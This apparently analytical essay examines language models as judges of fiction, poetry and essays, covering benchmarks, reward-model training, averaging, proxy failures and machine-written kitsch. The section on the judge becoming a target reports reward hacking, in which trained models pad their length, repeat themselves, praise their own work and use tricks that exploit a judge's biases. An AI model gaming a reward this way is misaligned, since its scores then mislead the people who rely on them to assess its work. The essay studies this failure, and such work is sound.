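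Being profound is also different from being well written, and people don't always reward obscurity in literature. The Czech readers found GPT-4.5's conventional stanzas more imaginative than poets' free verse. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Menschen mögen KI-Geschichten lieber* describes experiments in which about 2,500 adults rated short stories by human authors or by ChatGPT writing in the same style. Nearly all rated the ChatGPT stories higher, and the researchers suggest this may be because such stories are usually clearer and less complex. Readers like these might find Heilig's nonsense annoying. People seem most vulnerable to vague language that sounds wise, whereas the GPT models were vulnerable to the kind that sounded literary.

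People find more meaning in a text when they expect to find it. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites experiments in which readers saw the same metaphors credited either to a famous 20th-century poet or to a computer program. Readers rated the metaphors as more meaningful and interpreted them more richly when they were credited to the poet. If readers were told that Heilig's sentence about the eschaton came from a celebrated modernist, many would probably find meaning in it, so Moëll's worry about DeepSeek R1 and famous authors also applies to people.

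Even if individual people are as easy to fool as a model, a group of people may not be. Suppose 30% of readers would fall for a certain piece of nonsense. If five readers judge it independently, the chance that at least three of them fall for it is

10 × .3³ × .7² + 5 × .3⁴ × .7 + .3⁵ = .16.

If a model reliably mistakes nonsense for good literature, running it five times will produce five high scores. Human readers influence one another and often share tastes, so a panel's advantage over the model would usually be smaller than if they judged independently. Over time, a model used to judge thousands of entries will also repeat the same mistake throughout, and developers who train new models on its judgments could pass the mistake on.

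Shevlin accepts that this leaves processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation", and gives the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions. A writing contest judged by a language model would have the same weakness. An entrant who knows which model the organisers use could test fifty versions of a story on it before the deadline and submit the one with the highest score, which isn't possible with human judges.

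## Can better methods make model judges more reliable?

Better methods have brought model judges' assessments closer to those of human readers, but most of the gains are modest, and some disappear when the writing or the readers change. None of the main experiments has separate results for unconventional works, so we mostly have to infer how the methods would perform on them from what each method rewards.

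### Training on readers' choices

The most direct remedy is to train a model on many pairs of stories and readers' choices between them. Reward models usually learn from such pairs through the Bradley-Terry model (1952), the logistic formula from the example of the abstract painting and the landscape. It converts the difference between two works' scores into the probability that a reader prefers one to the other.

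If story A scores 2 and story B scores 1, the model predicts a .73 chance that a reader prefers A. The penalty for each training pair is −log P, where P is the chance the model gave to the story readers chose. Here the penalty is .31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, which raises the scores of chosen stories relative to the others. Because every story gets a single score, the model can't represent two groups of readers with opposite tastes.

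*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) applied this to stories from WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum that also supplied the human fiction in the study of 200 unlabelled stories. Other users upvote the stories they like. In each pair of stories, one had clearly more votes. The 43,827 training pairs came from stories posted before 2023, and the 2,480 test pairs came from later ones.

Raw vote counts would have been misleading because earlier stories had more time to collect votes. The researchers therefore kept only pairs in which the later story won. Longer stories also won 65% of those pairs, so the researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This filtering mattered more than the number of pairs. Small reward models trained on 395,000 and 1.03 million less carefully filtered pairs levelled off at 65% and 70% accuracy.

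Without training for the task, ten language models from 2024 and 2025 picked the more popular of two stories between 58% of the time (Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters) and 73% of the time (Claude 3.7 Sonnet). A Llama model of the same size reached 78% after training. With 2,480 test pairs, the trained model's five-point lead over Claude is too large to be luck.

Newer results on the same test are lower. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight reward models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which scored 57% to 70%. They didn't test the strongest closed models, so we don't know whether those have caught up with the trained judges.

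Upvotes measure what a large crowd of Reddit users enjoyed. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs, the winners often had a twist or a surprising joke, while many losers felt dry or confusing. One prompt asked for a twist ending in fifty words or fewer. In the winning story, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens her microphone and pours out shampoo. A judge that predicts this story's success has learned something about what readers enjoy. But votes also depend on when a story appeared and who wrote it, and Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged, as Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) noted in an earlier version of the paper.

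The researchers fitted a simple model to find which features of a story predicted winning. Self-referential storytelling, such as breaking the fourth wall, was among the strongest positive predictors, which suggests that these readers didn't punish every departure from ordinary narration. But such devices may be familiar on the forum, and the model was right only 61% of the time.

The trained judge was much less impressive on new machine-written stories. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and worst of each set. Crowd workers preferred its best pick to its worst 56.4% of the time. Readers disagree, so no judge could have scored close to 100%, but this is still a small margin between the best and worst of 64 stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this test, according to the 2025 version.

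### Training on editors' changes

Professional edits are another source of preference data. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and then edited by expert writers, with quality scores from before and after the edits. The researchers assumed that each edited version was better than its draft. They trained several reward models on 1,000 of these paragraphs. The best was ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that classifies text instead of writing it.

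They tested the models on 4,729 pairs from five collections. Experts judged four of the collections, and a crowd judged the fifth, which contains chatbot answers. The "human v. human" pairs compare excerpts by award-winning authors with creative-writing students' imitations. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people's choices. The last row gives results for the Reddit-trained judge, which Fein and colleagues ran on the same collections.

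| Judge | Human v. machine | *Art or Artifice?* stories | Edited v. unedited | Human v. human | Chatbot answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert edits | 99.8% | 80.6% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 51.0% | 74.3% |
| Pangram, an AI detector | 100.0% | 72.6% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 48.4% | 65.0% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 85.4% | 41.4% | 67.5% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o, given five examples | 39.5% | 68.8% | 40.3% | 67.3% | 55.5% | 54.3% |
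| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 47.7% | 55.4% | 40.9% |
| Trained on Reddit votes | 50.2% | 47.2% | 47.8% | 66.8% | 53.8% | 53.1% |

The judge trained on expert edits had the highest average accuracy, ten points above o3, a reasoning model from 2025. But this average makes the trained judge look better than it is. In the first collection, the human text was almost always the right answer, so a program that only detects machine writing got every pair right. GPT-4o, which strongly preferred machine text, got only 7.5% right. The third collection contains the same kind of edited paragraphs the judge was trained on. On the other three collections, o3 averaged 70.8% and the trained judge 66.3%.

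Training showed no benefit on the fourth collection, which matters most for a contest between human writers. The edit-trained judge, the Reddit-trained judge, o3 and GPT-4o with five examples all scored about 67%. With 300 pairs, the margin of error is about five points either way, so the test is too small to show which is best. Five examples in a prompt take far less work to prepare than a thousand edited paragraphs.

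The edit-trained judge is more useful for improving machine drafts. Nine professional writers ranked 100 sets of three passages, each containing a draft, a randomly chosen revision and the revision that the judge scored highest among twenty candidates. The judge's choice had the best average rank (1.58, against 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft). The writers agreed with the judge's preferences 66% of the time.

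The scores were also more reliable when they were further apart. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring passage only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, but 80% of the time when it was more than three points. A contest organiser could accept the model's choice when the gap is large and send close pairs to human readers.

The judge learned from corrections to ordinary machine prose, so it may be less reliable on unconventional work. Cutting purple prose from a chatbot's paragraph probably improves it, but a judge trained on such cuts could mark down a novelist who is ornate on purpose. The same training might help it give lower scores to the ornate nonsense that the GPT models rated highly, though nobody seems to have tested this.

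A later version of the judge was also trained on published human writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave every added paragraph by an award-winning author a 10 and every one by a student published in a prestigious magazine a 7.5. Nobody rated the individual paragraphs, so these labels reflect the writers' reputations. A judge trained on them may repeat the literary world's existing preferences, including its mistakes about new work.

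### Comparing with a published story

A judge may also do better when it has a good example for comparison. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tried this with the 48 stories from *Art or Artifice?*. For each of the fourteen creativity tests, the judge compared a machine story with the *New Yorker* story that had the same plot and gave it one of five ratings, from "significantly worse" (−2) to "significantly better" (+2). The judge rated each pair twice, with the order of the stories swapped, and the researchers added the two ratings. A total of −2 or higher counted as a pass, so a machine story could be rated slightly worse than the original both times and still pass.

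The researchers then ranked the three machine stories for each plot by the number of tests passed. Claude 3.5 put 75% of the story pairs in the same order as the experts, up from 64% with the original yes/no questions. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 64% to 72%. Both models date from 2024.

These gains are uncertain. Twelve plots with three stories each give only 36 pairs, so Claude's improvement amounts to four more correct pairs. A standard 95% confidence interval around its score of 75% runs from about 59% to 86%. The researchers also chose the cutoff of −2 because it gave the best agreement, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new stories. Results also varied with the number of points on the rating scale. For Qwen2-72B, the rank correlation with experts was .22 on a five-point scale, −.07 on a three-point scale and .01 on a seven-point scale. Much of this variation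 may be noise, since there is no obvious reason why five points should be so much better.

It is also hard to find a *New Yorker* story with the same plot as a contest entry to use as a reference, and a less similar reference may not help. When Chhun and colleagues showed their judge a human-written story, agreement on single stories fell.

The method looks especially risky for unconventional work. Suppose a writer tells a family's history entirely through shopping lists, and the reference is a conventional short story. The judge could easily mark the story down for pacing and character development because the lists don't handle them in the usual way. Li and colleagues warn that reference texts could disadvantage unconventional work, but they didn't measure the effect. Using several references in very different forms might reduce the problem.

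### Asking for reasons

In *LitBench*, training a judge to explain itself before giving a verdict lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write explanations for the training pairs, then taught smaller models to write similar explanations before choosing, a method called distillation. Untrained judges were right more often when their explanations discussed the plot, but most features of the explanations had little relation to accuracy.

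*Beyond Correctness* (2025) seems to show that reward models judge writing more accurately when they reason before choosing. It tests judges on 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts, all written by models, in genres from poetry to advertising. The researchers removed texts with obvious errors and kept the lengths similar, so that judges had to rely on creativity, style and emotional effect. The paper reports 81.8% accuracy for reward models that reason first, compared with 52.7% for ordinary ones. But only one model reached 81.8%, and only in English. The other two reasoning reward models scored 56.8% and 62.5%. General models with a reasoning mode, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, had no advantage over other general models.

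The 81.8% result, which came from a 7-billion-parameter model in the RM-R1 series, also hasn't carried over to other tests. Li, Wang and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model from the same series on the *LitBench* pairs, and it scored 65%. *RMGAP* (2026) finds the opposite pattern, with reward models that generate text getting worse on writing tasks while one that only outputs scores reached 68%. It suggests that variation in the wording and formatting of long texts may interfere with the judgments of the models that generate text.

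The results by genre in *Beyond Correctness* are weak evidence about reasoning. One judge scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another scored 81.8%, which the paper treats as a sign of serious instability. Those percentages match two and nine correct answers out of eleven. If the set was that small, much of the difference could be due to chance.

Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026), in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, trained three small models to review stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words on the fourteen creativity tests. Models trained to give only scores and comments finished nearly every report. Those that first wrote out their reasoning finished only 86% to 91%. When they failed, it was usually because they got stuck repeating themselves, and one wrote the same sentence about a story's pacing 703 times.

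For stories that one of these models managed to score both with and without written reasoning, its scores were closer to the target scores with reasoning. But the targets came from other models rather than people, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether reasoning improves small models' taste. It does show that long reasoning can make them unstable.

Explanations helped more in the work with expert edits. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of paragraphs, and its average accuracy rose from 57.6% to 70.2% when they added written reasons to the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these reasons using examples from two professional writers. But the model scored 43% on the human v. human pairs, which is below chance.

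The quality of the reasons could explain some of these differences. A judge choosing between two stories will be right half the time by luck, so training that rewards only correct choices can also reinforce bad reasons. *EnGRICH* tries to fix this with a second model, which learns from 12,000 human critiques to list the points a good critique should make. Suppose a critique gets m points right, misses u and gets e wrong. When its final choice is correct, it earns a bonus in proportion to

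q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

If three points are right, one is missing and one is wrong, q is .67. On the *LitBench* pairs, this training raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, from 67.0% to 69.6%. Training the model to imitate the human critiques lowered its accuracy to 63.8%. But one method of training on preferences alone reached 69.3%, so the reasons improved accuracy on stories by only 0.3 percentage points.

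In earlier experiments, reasoning didn't make ratings of sketches more accurate or stop GPT from preferring ornate nonsense. Writing an explanation could also lead a model judging an unconventional story to favour qualities that are easy to name, such as a clear structure, but this is a guess that these experiments didn't test.

### Averaging several judges

Averaging works when judges make different mistakes. If one model scores a story a point too high and another scores it a point too low, the average is right. Suppose that n judges have errors of equal variance σ², and that any two judges' errors correlate at ρ. The variance of the average error is

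σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If judges' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging five judges reduces the variance to σ²/5. If ρ is .6, averaging five reduces it only to .68σ², and averaging a thousand still leaves about .6σ², because averaging doesn't remove the error that judges share.

Averaging the scores from Claude Haiku and Claude Opus clearly helped on the contest essays, so their errors must have differed. But many models share the preference for machine text, so averaging would not remove it and might make the result look more trustworthy because the judges agree.

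Training may also create shared errors. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training barely increased the judges' preference for predictable stories. But when asked which story was more creative, every judge with this training failed a basic competence check that both versions without it passed. Averaging the trained judges might not fix an error like this, because they all make it.

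Low agreement between judges is also a problem. Before building their training data, Liu and colleagues tested three model reviewers and dropped one that gave a 10 in 93% of its ratings. The average of the other two reviewers' scores had a reliability of .21. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take about eighteen such judges to reach the usual minimum of .70. Part of the disagreement may come from one reviewer being harsher than the other, which wouldn't affect the rankings. But even high reliability would show only that the models agreed with one another.

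Before averaging judges' scores, it helps to find out where their errors come from. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) used three judges from different companies, each with three prompts, on 11,012 pairs of responses to marketing briefs. One prompt explicitly rewarded surprising and unconventional ideas. This design can separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the prompt's wording, so an organiser can see whether adding a model or changing the question would help more.

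Averaging can also hurt an experimental work that divides the judges, just as it hurt the abstract painting that divided viewers. An organiser can avoid this by recording how far apart each work's scores are and having people read the works whose scores differ most.

### Keeping experts in the loop

Expert readers can catch faults that a model judge misses or doesn't weigh properly. Surge AI, which sells human ratings, argues this with Hemingway-bench, a ranking of models based on more than 5,000 blind comparisons by professional screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and other experienced writers. It presents the ranking as an alternative to EQ-Bench, which uses a Claude model as the judge. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) describes EQ-Bench as comparing responses to 32 prompts on nine criteria, with measures to reduce biases such as length, order and poetic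 incoherence.

Surge AI says that EQ-Bench's judge agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". This would be worse than guessing, but "as little as" suggests that it is the lowest of several figures. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts agreed with one another. Surge AI has an interest in showing that automatic judges fail, and it chose which examples to publish.

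One of those examples still suggests that adding a criterion for a known fault may not be enough if the judge rewards the same fault under other criteria. The prompt asked for a story about going from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One response had four metaphors in its first five sentences, and several experts all preferred a plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash. EQ-Bench's judge chose the overwritten story, even though it preferred Gemini's on the two criteria about verbosity and poetic overload. It favoured the overwritten story on the remaining seven, including coherence, so it seems to have detected the overwriting without letting it affect the rest of its assessment.

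Expert ratings are expensive, and one expert is rarely enough for a reliable rating. In *Art or Artifice?*, one expert reading of a story cost $20. Chakrabarty and colleagues later paid writers $100 to rank ten sets of three short passages. If a single expert's reliability is .33, as it was for the poets who rated poems, it takes five experts to raise the reliability of their average rating to .71. At $20 per reading, having five experts each read 140 stories would cost $14,000.

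A model can reduce this cost by making a shortlist. At about 50 cents an entry, as in the contest-essay test, it could rank all 140 stories for $70, and five experts could then read the top 42 for another $4,200. But if the scores roughly follow a normal distribution and the model correlates at .76 with the experts, the shortlist will leave out about two of the 14 stories the experts would have liked best, or about five if the correlation is .50.

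If the model is bad at judging unconventional stories, the missing stories are likely to include some of them. Reading a few rejected entries helps, but choosing them at random is inefficient. If five of the best stories are among the 98 rejects, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them only about 42% of the time. Choosing the rejects that several model judges disagree about most should find more of the works that divide opinion. A few random choices are still worthwhile, because disagreement won't reveal a story that all the models misjudged in the same way.

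## Can model ratings stand in for what people value?

A model's rating is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. On the contest essays, it was a good proxy for what a blog's readers liked, but it may not be a good proxy for what critics admire or what people will still read in fifty years. It also tends to become a worse proxy once someone tries to raise it.

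### Liked, admired, treasured or lasting

A rating could stand for several kinds of value, so anyone who relies on one should say which kind they mean. A thriller can delight thousands of people who forget it within a week. Critics may admire a novel that few people finish. Someone may treasure a clumsy poem because it describes his father. Some books fail when they are published but find readers a century later.

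Experiments with model judges mostly concern what a crowd likes at first reading, as measured by sources such as votes by a blog's readers, or what experts esteem, as measured by sources such as the choices of magazine editors. When researchers average the ratings, they lose what one reader treasures. Philosophy bear suggests that a model could recommend essays based on what a particular person has liked before, which would target individual taste directly, but hasn't tested the idea.

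Nobody can yet check whether the new stories a model rates highest will last. Old books are little help, because a current model's training data probably shows which of them became classics. A fair test would need a model trained only on text written before, say, 1920. It could rank that year's novels without any data on their later reputations.

Good agreement with one group says surprisingly little about agreement with another. If a model's ratings correlate at a with a crowd's, and the crowd's correlate at c with experts', the model's correlation with the experts can lie anywhere in the range

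ac ± √((1 − a²)(1 − c²)).

With a = .76 and c = .3, this ranges from -.39 to .85. The model's ratings could predict expert opinion very well or be misleading, and we can only find out by comparing them with experts' ratings.

### Human ratings are proxies too

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, had 696 non-expert readers rate ten short poems. Five were by well-known poets, and five were by ChatGPT-3.5 in the styles of other well-known poets. Every machine poem scored higher for overall quality than every human one, with an average gap of about one point on a seven-point scale. Readers gave lower ratings when the researchers told them that AI had written the poems, so a fondness for machines doesn't explain the result.

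Porter and Machery think the readers preferred the machine poems because those poems were easier to understand. In a separate experiment, 1,634 people guessed who had written each poem and could explain their guesses. About 90% of them read poetry a few times a year or less. In 144 explanations, they said that a human poem didn't make sense, compared with only 29 for machine poems.

Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, accepts that explanation but objects to the paper's title and the press coverage. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read all fifty machine poems the researchers had collected and found almost nothing original in them. In one, art "helps us to cope and to cope". Apart from one that copied Chaucer, all but two used a simple alternating rhythm, and most had four-line stanzas with plain rhymes. A rule based only on stanza form and rhyme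 classified about 88% of the poems correctly, whereas people guessing the author were right 46.6% of the time. Davis devised the rule after seeing the poems, which inflates that figure, but it also classified 85% of a separate anthology of 702 human poems correctly. Anyone who knew what to look for could therefore have told the poems apart easily.

His judgement of their quality is less secure, because he knew which poems were by the machine, and such knowledge lowered ratings in the experiment too. But anyone can check the rhymes and rhythms he counted. He calls a preference for a cheerful, shallow poem perfectly reasonable, even though he considers it close to an objective truth that the real Whitman poem is better. He also suspects that poets who wrote for a wide public, such as Longfellow or Kipling, would have done better than difficult ones.

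People made similar choices long before language models existed. Davis cites George Orwell's account of an experiment by the critic I. A. Richards, who gave his students thirteen unsigned poems in the 1920s. The students responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne, and some praised what Orwell called spurious bombast by Alfred Noyes. Orwell took this as evidence that many poetry lovers can't tell good poems from bad. Donne's reputation was then at its height, so the result could also mean that some of the admiration for famous poems depends on the poet's name.

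Barbour, Gelder and Sumner (2025), in *Technologies of Literature*, object to judging literature by adding up isolated preferences. They argue that literary judgement draws on shared traditions and that readers can cultivate it. A reader baffled by a T. S. Eliot poem may come to love it after a good teacher shows her how to read it. A single rating from someone new to poetry can't reflect that change. This is a strong reason not to treat such ratings as a verdict on the poems. But the three scholars go too far in calling the findings "trivial at best", because publishers and websites depend on ordinary readers' first reactions.

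Philosophy bear proposes comparing the model's ratings with a panel's as well as the crowd's. Researchers would recruit ten to twenty people whose collective judgement the blog's readers would trust above their own, rather than simply deferring to official experts. If the model and the panel tended to disagree with the crowd in the same ways, some of the model's apparent errors would be better judgement than the crowd's. But the panel might just be the people with the most prestige, so agreement with it would not prove that the model had found the best essays.

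### What happens when a proxy does the choosing

A contest organiser cares less about a correlation than about which works get through. If the judge's scores and readers' scores follow a normal distribution and correlate at r, and the judge picks the top share p, the picks will average

r × φ(z) / p

standard deviations above the mean in readers' eyes. Here z is the score that a share p of entries exceed, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point. For the top 10%, φ(z)/p is 1.755. A judge that correlates at .76 with readers, as in the essay test, will therefore choose works that average about 1.33 standard deviations above the mean. At a correlation of .3, the figure is about .53. A single judge could produce both results at once, if it correlated at .76 with the crowd and .3 with experts. The crowd would think the shortlist very good, and the experts would find it only somewhat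 better than a random selection.

These averages can also hide unfairness to a small group. Suppose a judge marks unusual works down by half a standard deviation although readers like them as much as the others. About 3.7% of the unusual works will then pass a bar that 10% of the others pass. Even an unusual work that readers place two standard deviations above the mean would have a 34% chance of passing, compared with 64% for an equally well-liked work that isn't unusual.

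If one work in twenty is unusual, a half-point penalty on those works lowers the overall correlation only from .76 to about .756, which the organiser would hardly notice. The penalty is hypothetical, and the evidence on how models treat unusual works is mixed. But a high correlation doesn't rule out such a penalty, so an organiser who cares about unusual work has to test for it separately.

### When the judge becomes a target

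Ranking finished works limits the harm a judge's errors can do, because the writers mostly didn't know about them. Training a model to please the judge removes this protection. The model writes many attempts, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of writing more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum:

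score = true quality + bias + noise.

The model can raise its score by writing better or by including more of whatever the judge overrates. When training raises the score mainly through the judge's bias, researchers call it *reward hacking*.

A small bias can make a judge's scores misleading even if they closely track quality among ordinary submissions. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge adds .3 points for every standard deviation of ornate phrasing. If quality and ornateness are unrelated among ordinary submissions, the judge's scores correlate with quality at 1/√(1 + .3²) = .96. But a model that learns to write ten standard deviations more ornately than usual gains 3 points without any other improvement, which is the difference between an average story and the best of about 740.

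Several experiments in creative writing have produced this kind of failure. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained to please an ordinary reward model wrote responses about 50% longer than those of a model that had only learned from examples, with more than three times as much explanation and praise of its own work. A different training method, which took its reward from a model that writes its judgements as text, kept the responses close to their original length and cut the self-praise to less than half. The problem therefore depends both on training against a judge and on how that judge provides its reward.

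*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found a similar pattern in repetition. Training a small model on rubric scores raised its repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58, and stray symbols appeared mid-sentence. The paper's own method, which uses pairwise comparisons and a planned sequence of training tasks, lowered repetition to 7.52. Less repetition doesn't by itself mean better stories, but the result shows that reward hacking isn't inevitable.

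Other faults are harder to count. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that adds new penalties during training as faults appear. One penalty covers dialogue that sounds dramatic but goes in circles, as when "I want to die" gets the reply "You are dead". Others cover stories of more than 2,000 words with repeated confrontations and multiple epilogues, and one includes a note that shorter, more focused stories had scored lower. The system added several overlapping length penalties, so the first evidently didn't cover every way of padding a story.

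Correcting one fault can also encourage another. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained with rewards from a small judge model wrote overlong replies, repeated recent lines and used brackets to offer several answers at once. When the researchers added a reward based on length, new tricks appeared. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't used in training, perhaps because it is a much stronger judge or because the tricks exploited weaknesses specific to the small one. Either way, it makes sense to check training results with a judge that didn't supply the reward.

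There is also evidence that training against a model judge can work. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) reports that a small model trained this way reached "excellence rates" of 92.4% to 96.6% on three evaluations, ahead of models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The more the evaluators share the training judge's biases, the less convincing these figures are. Professional writers also preferred passages that a judge had picked as the best of twenty revisions. Picking among revisions exploits the judge's weaknesses much less than thousands of training steps would.

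Heilig, whose ornate nonsense the GPT-5 models rated highly, suspects that this kind of training explains GPT-5's own literary prose, because it taught GPT-5 to write what other models rate highly rather than what people find coherent. The News' *ChatGPT gives high rank to meaningless sentences sparking academic concern* also reports his warning that such effects could pass through several generations of models, because companies increasingly use models to judge one another during development.

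His experiment supports only part of this account, because it didn't examine how OpenAI trained the models. A model could write strange prose and rate it highly because it learned both habits from the same texts. To test this account, researchers would need to train two copies of a model the same way, except that a judge with this weakness would reward only one, and then compare their prose.

### Do language models write kitsch?

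Even a judge that predicted people's preferences perfectly could lead a model to write badly, if people enjoy writing that has little artistic merit. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, argue that this describes much of what language models produce. Kitsch is work that looks like art but aims at mass appeal, such as a sentimental song or a garden gnome. The first three steps of their argument come from the philosopher Tomas Kulka:

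1. Kitsch relies on stock emotions that many people share, such as nostalgia or love of family.
2. It is competent and conventional in form, so people recognise its subject instantly.
3. It adds little to how people think or feel about that subject, and so has little artistic value.
4. Models learn to predict the next word, which favours conventional wording and common emotions.
5. Developers then train them on human preferences, which favours mass appeal.
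6. A model has no artistic intention, so it has nothing of its own to communicate.
7. Models used to make art therefore generally produce kitsch.

Klinge and colleagues go too far in calling this an almost necessary result of how developers currently train models, because the fourth and fifth steps describe tendencies that developers can influence. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* used an unrelated model to measure how surprising the stories of two small model families were. The stories became about 9% less surprising in one family and 25% in the other after the models learned to imitate example answers. Further training on preferences didn't make them any less surprising by this measure. Much of the conventionality therefore came from imitating a particular set of examples, and developers could choose stranger ones. They could also take preferences from experts instead of a crowd.

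The sixth step is the most disputed. Barbour and colleagues argue that meaning arises between a text and its readers, so a text can have meaning even if its producer has no inner life. They don't claim that this makes machine writing as good as human writing. Klinge and colleagues consider giving a model a simulated inner monologue, but object that the monologue would be kitsch because a model generated it. This objection assumes what they are trying to prove. They accept that a person with an original idea can use a model to carry it out, so their argument applies mainly when nobody is guiding the work.

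They also tested whether readers see machine stories as kitsch. They took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash-fiction competition and had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, summarise each premise. GPT-4o then wrote a new story from each premise without seeing the original. In a first study, 60 people who didn't know who had written the stories chose the kitschier one in each pair. They picked the machine story 50.7% of the time. Their explanations showed that they meant very different things by "kitsch".

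In the main study, 101 people each chose one of four definitions before they judged the stories.

| Definition of kitsch | Readers | Machine story judged kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
| Appeals to a niche taste | 27 | 42.2% |
| All readers | 101 | 59.5% |

The first two definitions match the philosophical account, and readers who chose them mostly agreed with Klinge and colleagues. But almost half the readers chose the other two and mostly called the human story kitschier. The experiment therefore supports the claim that GPT-4o's stories are more sentimental and easier to read, but it can't show that they lack artistic value, the third part of the definition.

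Readers enjoyed the machine story more in 67% of the comparisons, and the preference was similar in all four groups. Among those who defined kitsch as easy reading, 80% enjoyed the machine story more when they had judged it the kitschier one, compared with 52% when they had judged the human story kitschier. These readers evidently liked the stories partly because they were easy to read. A model judge that correctly predicted their enjoyment would rate stories higher for qualities that Klinge and colleagues consider a fault.

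The way the researchers produced the stories may have exaggerated the difference. One original begins with a man drinking on a park bench. GPT-4o's summary mentions a parent's "heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss", and the story it wrote from that summary has a father clutching his dead daughter's stuffed lion and resolving to change. Part of the sentimentality may have come from the summary. Asking people to write stories from the same summaries would show how much. Newer models would also need testing.

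### Contests, screening and unread writers

The best argument for model judges is that much good writing gets almost no attention. Philosophy bear points out that a writer's success depends on quality and on self-promotion, which includes connections, good looks and shamelessness. Many finalists in the blog contest had small audiences or none. Claude Haiku alone can judge an essay for 5 to 10 cents. The forum LessWrong receives about ten posts a day, according to Philosophy bear, and a few early votes may decide which ones people read. Even with the 50-cent method, rating every post would cost about $5 a day.

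Philosophy bear estimates that the version of Opus that predicted votes was about as useful as eight randomly chosen readers, but warns that this depends on the assumptions. If the essays had 32 readers each, the figure would be about five if a single reader was as reliable as the poets who rated poems, and more than fifty if a single reader was only as reliable as the students. Even the equivalent of five readers would be a large gain for an essay that would otherwise have had none.

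Using a model to find neglected work is much less risky than using it to reject submissions. If a model misjudges an essay by a writer with 37 subscribers, she loses little because few people would have read it anyway, but a novelist whose manuscript would once have reached an editor loses a real chance if a model rejects it first. Philosophy bear wants models to be one of several ways for writing to reach readers, because the models' errors aren't random and crowds sometimes have terrible taste.

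The danger grows if many organisations use the same model. Suppose ten magazines each accept 10% of submissions. If their editors judged independently, a typical story sent to all ten would have a 65% chance (1 − .9¹⁰) of at least one acceptance. If all ten relied on one model that always gave the same verdict, the chance would stay at 10%. Real editors share some tastes, so their true figure is below 65%. But one editor can still love a story that another dislikes, which is especially valuable for work that divides opinion.

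An informal test offers early signs of what a single taste might look like. After Philosophy bear announced a contest judged by models, jonasmoman, in *What is good writing?*, gave pairs of essays to Gemini and Claude models with the prompt from the original experiment. The models seemed to favour emotionally resonant prose, and those with more reasoning ability also greatly overrated formal notation. Plain, careful analysis of a complicated subject did worse than either. jonasmoman thinks people largely share the taste for resonance, which would make the models good predictors of human taste but poor guides to important ideas. The test reports no scores and relied partly on the models' explanations of their own verdicts, which can be misleading.

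If jonasmoman is right about notation, entrants could add it to their essays just to raise their scores. Testing drafts on the judge would help them even if they didn't know its biases. Suppose its scores for equally good versions of a story have a standard deviation of .2, where 1 is the standard deviation across all entries. The highest-scoring of fifty versions would score about .45 higher than a typical one. This would raise an average entrant's chance of passing a bar that only 10% of entries clear to about 20%, without improving the story. An organiser can make this harder by keeping the model and prompt secret and changing them each year.

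High scores for prizewinning work can be unreliable too. In The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a critic who had only begun reading the winning stories thought that they weren't slop but were "not especially good", while ChatGPT rated them very highly. This is only one critic's first impression, but the disagreement illustrates why a contest that hopes to impress critics shouldn't rely on a model alone to choose the winners.

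Besides accuracy, it matters that many people enter contests partly hoping that someone will read their work. Philosophy bear similarly argues that people who are learning to write deserve readers, and so opposes machine marking of students' essays even if the machine marks as well as a good teacher. Using a model to send neglected essays to human readers respects the wish to be read, but having only a model read a contest's losing entries doesn't.
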